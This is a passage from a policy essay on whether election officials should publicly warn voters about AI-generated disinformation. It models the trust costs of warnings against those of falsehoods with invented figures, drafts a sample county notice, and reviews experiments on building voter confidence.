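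A second dispute concerns whether AI interference will resemble past interference. Simon and Altay think that people will adapt to fakes much as they did to radio and Photoshop. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubts that American election security can adapt as fast as foreign capabilities grow. Frances Haugen, the former Facebook data engineer turned whistleblower, told Xinhua that an influence operation of a quality impossible in 2016 is now extremely cheap, and that operators can keep altering a post until one version gets past the moderators.

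Cheap production by itself does little to answer Simon and Altay, whose argument is about the audience, because making more versions of a post doesn't mean more people will read it. Haugen's point about moderators is better, because it concerns how many people a fake reaches. The record up to 2024 is also a poor guide to tools that improve within months, although the 2026 midterms, which involved far more AI, also passed without the predicted disaster. It seems sensible for officials to announce the operations they have found and to leave forecasts out of their public statements. Voters can't do much with a forecast, and each one that fails gives them a reason to ignore the next warning.

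How much harm a discovered secret does is the least studied of these questions. Hogue blames secrecy for much of Canada's uproar over leaks, but the experiments on warnings did not compare early disclosure with a secret that came out later. The chance of discovery grows with the number of people who know. If 50 people know of an operation, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it (an invented figure), the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39 percent.

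The researcher Thomas Juneau proposed a compromise to Canadian members of parliament. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he thought officials should publish their criteria for speaking out during a campaign and be more open about cases that don't meet them, after the election if necessary. But a disclosure after the vote reaches the losers when they most want a reason to complain. Officials could reduce this problem by setting the publication date before voting starts, so that nobody can say they chose it to suit the winner.

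Whom people believe may matter more than what officials say. The transparency argument tends to assume that the government tells the truth about interference. CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) reports that by October 2026 senior Democrats had rehearsed what to do if President Trump alleged foreign interference in the midterms. News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they're wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026) adds that they wanted intelligence leaders to be reachable immediately if he did so to discredit the results. Trump blamed voting machines instead, but the episode shows a danger in making official announcements routine, because an incumbent who is losing can make one too. In Romania, official findings of interference led to the annulment of an election.

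### The arithmetic of reach and effect

Part of the disagreement is about quantities, and a worked example shows which ones matter. All the numbers in it are invented. Let trust run from 1 to 5, and let

*average loss of trust = share of people reached × loss per person reached*

A warning that reaches 60 percent of voters and lowers each one's trust by 0.05 points reduces average trust by 0.03 points. A falsehood that reaches 5 percent of voters and lowers each one's trust by 0.4 points reduces the average by 0.02 points. The warning does more harm in total, even though the falsehood does eight times as much harm to each person it reaches.

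However, the falsehood will circulate whether or not an official warns about it, so the choice is between the falsehood alone and the warning plus whatever damage the falsehood still does. Suppose the warning reaches 60 percent of the falsehood's audience, the same share it reaches of everybody, and halves the damage to those people. It then prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.006 of damage, leaving 0.014. The total damage is 0.02 with silence and 0.03 + 0.014 = 0.044 with a warning. Even a warning that fully protected everyone who heard it would prevent only 0.012, less than the 0.03 it causes.

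For a single hearer, the warning is worth giving if

*loss from the warning < chance of meeting the falsehood × share of the damage prevented × damage*

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.05 and the right-hand side is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.01. The reach of the warning cancels out of the comparison. If a warning does more harm than good to the average hearer, broadcasting it more widely increases the harm, and if it does more good than harm, officials should spread it as far as they can.

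The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Loss if officials stay silent | Loss if they warn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0.044 |
| The falsehood reaches 40 percent of voters | 0.160 | 0.142 |
| The warning costs each hearer only 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Officials warn only 6 percent of voters, including four-fifths of the falsehood's audience | 0.020 | 0.015 |
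| The warning also leads platforms to cut the falsehood's reach to 1 percent | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| A silent government runs a 30 percent risk of a leak that reaches 60 percent and costs each 0.2 | 0.056 | 0.044 |
| The same people hear five warnings, and the losses add up | 0.020 | 0.164 |

On these figures, warning the public is better if the falsehood would reach more than 25 percent of voters, if the warning does almost no harm, or if officials can aim it at the people who will see the falsehood. It is also better if the chance of the secret leaking is above 20 percent, as it would be with 23 insiders who each had a 1 percent chance of leaking it. Action by platforms does not justify the warning here, because the falsehood would have reached few voters anyway. If it would otherwise have reached 40 percent of voters, cutting its reach to 1 percent would do far more good than the warning does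 harm.

The example also counts every kind of lost trust alike. Alarmist articles mostly lower satisfaction with democracy, while fraud claims make people doubt the count, which is closer to refusing the result. In the original example, the warning would be worthwhile for anyone who thinks a point of trust in the count matters more than five times as much as a point of satisfaction, which is not an absurd view. The example also doesn't address whether a government may hide things from voters to keep average trust higher. People who think it may not will want disclosure even where silence would lose less trust.

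### A middle course

The sums favour a warning that is cheap in trust and goes mainly to people who may meet the falsehood. A county office could write one like this, about an invented case:

> A video of workers shredding ballots in Maple County is fake, and the room in it does not belong to the county. About 40,000 people had watched it by noon today. All 61,200 ballots are in our locked store, and the count has not changed. On Thursday, officials from both parties will compare 500 paper ballots with the machine totals, and any voter may watch.

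The notice identifies one claim, gives its scale, lists what it did not affect and explains how officials check the votes. It doesn't mention AI, because the method of forgery doesn't affect where the ballots are. A statement that "AI-generated content threatens the integrity of our elections" gives none of this information, and voters could apply it to any result they disliked.

Officials and researchers have proposed rules along these lines. Government of Canada guidance on election interference recommends "simple but specific language" and a non-partisan expert group to assess reports and notify the public. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, another witness before Canadian members of parliament praised Australia's "controlled transparency". Officials there release unambiguous information that the agencies have verified, and they leave out active investigations. A rule like this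 would have stopped some of the claims that Hogue criticised. It would also delay some warnings that turn out to be true, and the American senators were unwilling to accept such delays when they asked for early disclosure of incomplete information.

Hogue wants the panel of civil servants responsible for public warnings to issue a statement at the start of every campaign, explaining who its members are and how it decides. If voters are used to hearing from the panel, a later announcement should alarm them less. She also suggests that the government consider letting the panel take milder steps than a full public announcement, for example when interference touches only one or two districts. Officials should correct a specific fake at once, but publish judgements about a foreign government's intentions well before the vote or on a date fixed in advance.

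#### What researchers have tested

The best-tested form of transparency is explaining how officials check the votes. In three experiments by Carey and colleagues, facts about election security raised confidence in elections, and adding a warning about misleading tactics had no clear benefit. They also cite findings that corrections about how officials secure elections work better than corrections about who won. Explaining how officials test voting machines should therefore persuade more people than saying the result was legitimate.

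Boudreau, Gaudette and colleagues (2026), in *How Research–Practice Partnerships Can Strengthen Experiments Designed to Build Trust*, tested such an explanation with a real official. Stephen Richer, then the recorder of Maricopa County, Arizona, had described the county's counting safeguards in a television interview during the 2022 election. The researchers had him record an advertisement in almost the same words. Just before the 2024 election, 4,538 Americans each saw the interview, the advertisement or a car commercial.

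The advertisement and the interview both raised confidence that Maricopa County would count votes as voters intended, by about 0.27 points on a scale from 1 to 4, or 9 points out of 100. The interview worked as well as the advertisement, which is useful to an office with no advertising budget. Neither did much for trust in elections elsewhere. But the viewers came from all over the country, so most of them gained trust in a county other than their own, and voters usually lack trust in distant places.

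Researchers have tested early communication as well as the prebunking of specific rumours discussed above. UC San Diego's *Election Officials Can Boost Voter Trust in Delayed Results with Early Communication* describes an experiment with 10,000 Americans in which even a brief message from election officials helped maintain trust when results came late. This matters in close elections, where days of waiting give losing candidates the most opportunity to allege fraud.

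The evidence on stating the scale of a threat is mixed. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's balanced article calmed readers without lowering their satisfaction with democracy, but the infographic that called misinformation rare and unpersuasive did lower satisfaction. Both described misinformation in general. A figure about a specific video, such as "40,000 people had watched it by noon", is easier to believe, but it could also send more people to look for the video. None of these experiments separately tested the effect of saying what was not affected. Officials should be careful with such statements, because if a miscounted batch were found a week later, they would look like liars to the voters they most needed to convince.

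Almost all of this evidence comes from surveys whose participants had agreed to pay attention. Bergeron-Boutin, Clayton and colleagues wrote in *Communicating with Voters to Build Trust in the U.S. Election System* (2023) that researchers knew little about how such messages work in the real world, and urged election officials to run randomised trials with academics. A state could do this cheaply by sending a notice like Maple County's to a random half of its counties and asking voters, after the result is announced, whether they accept it.
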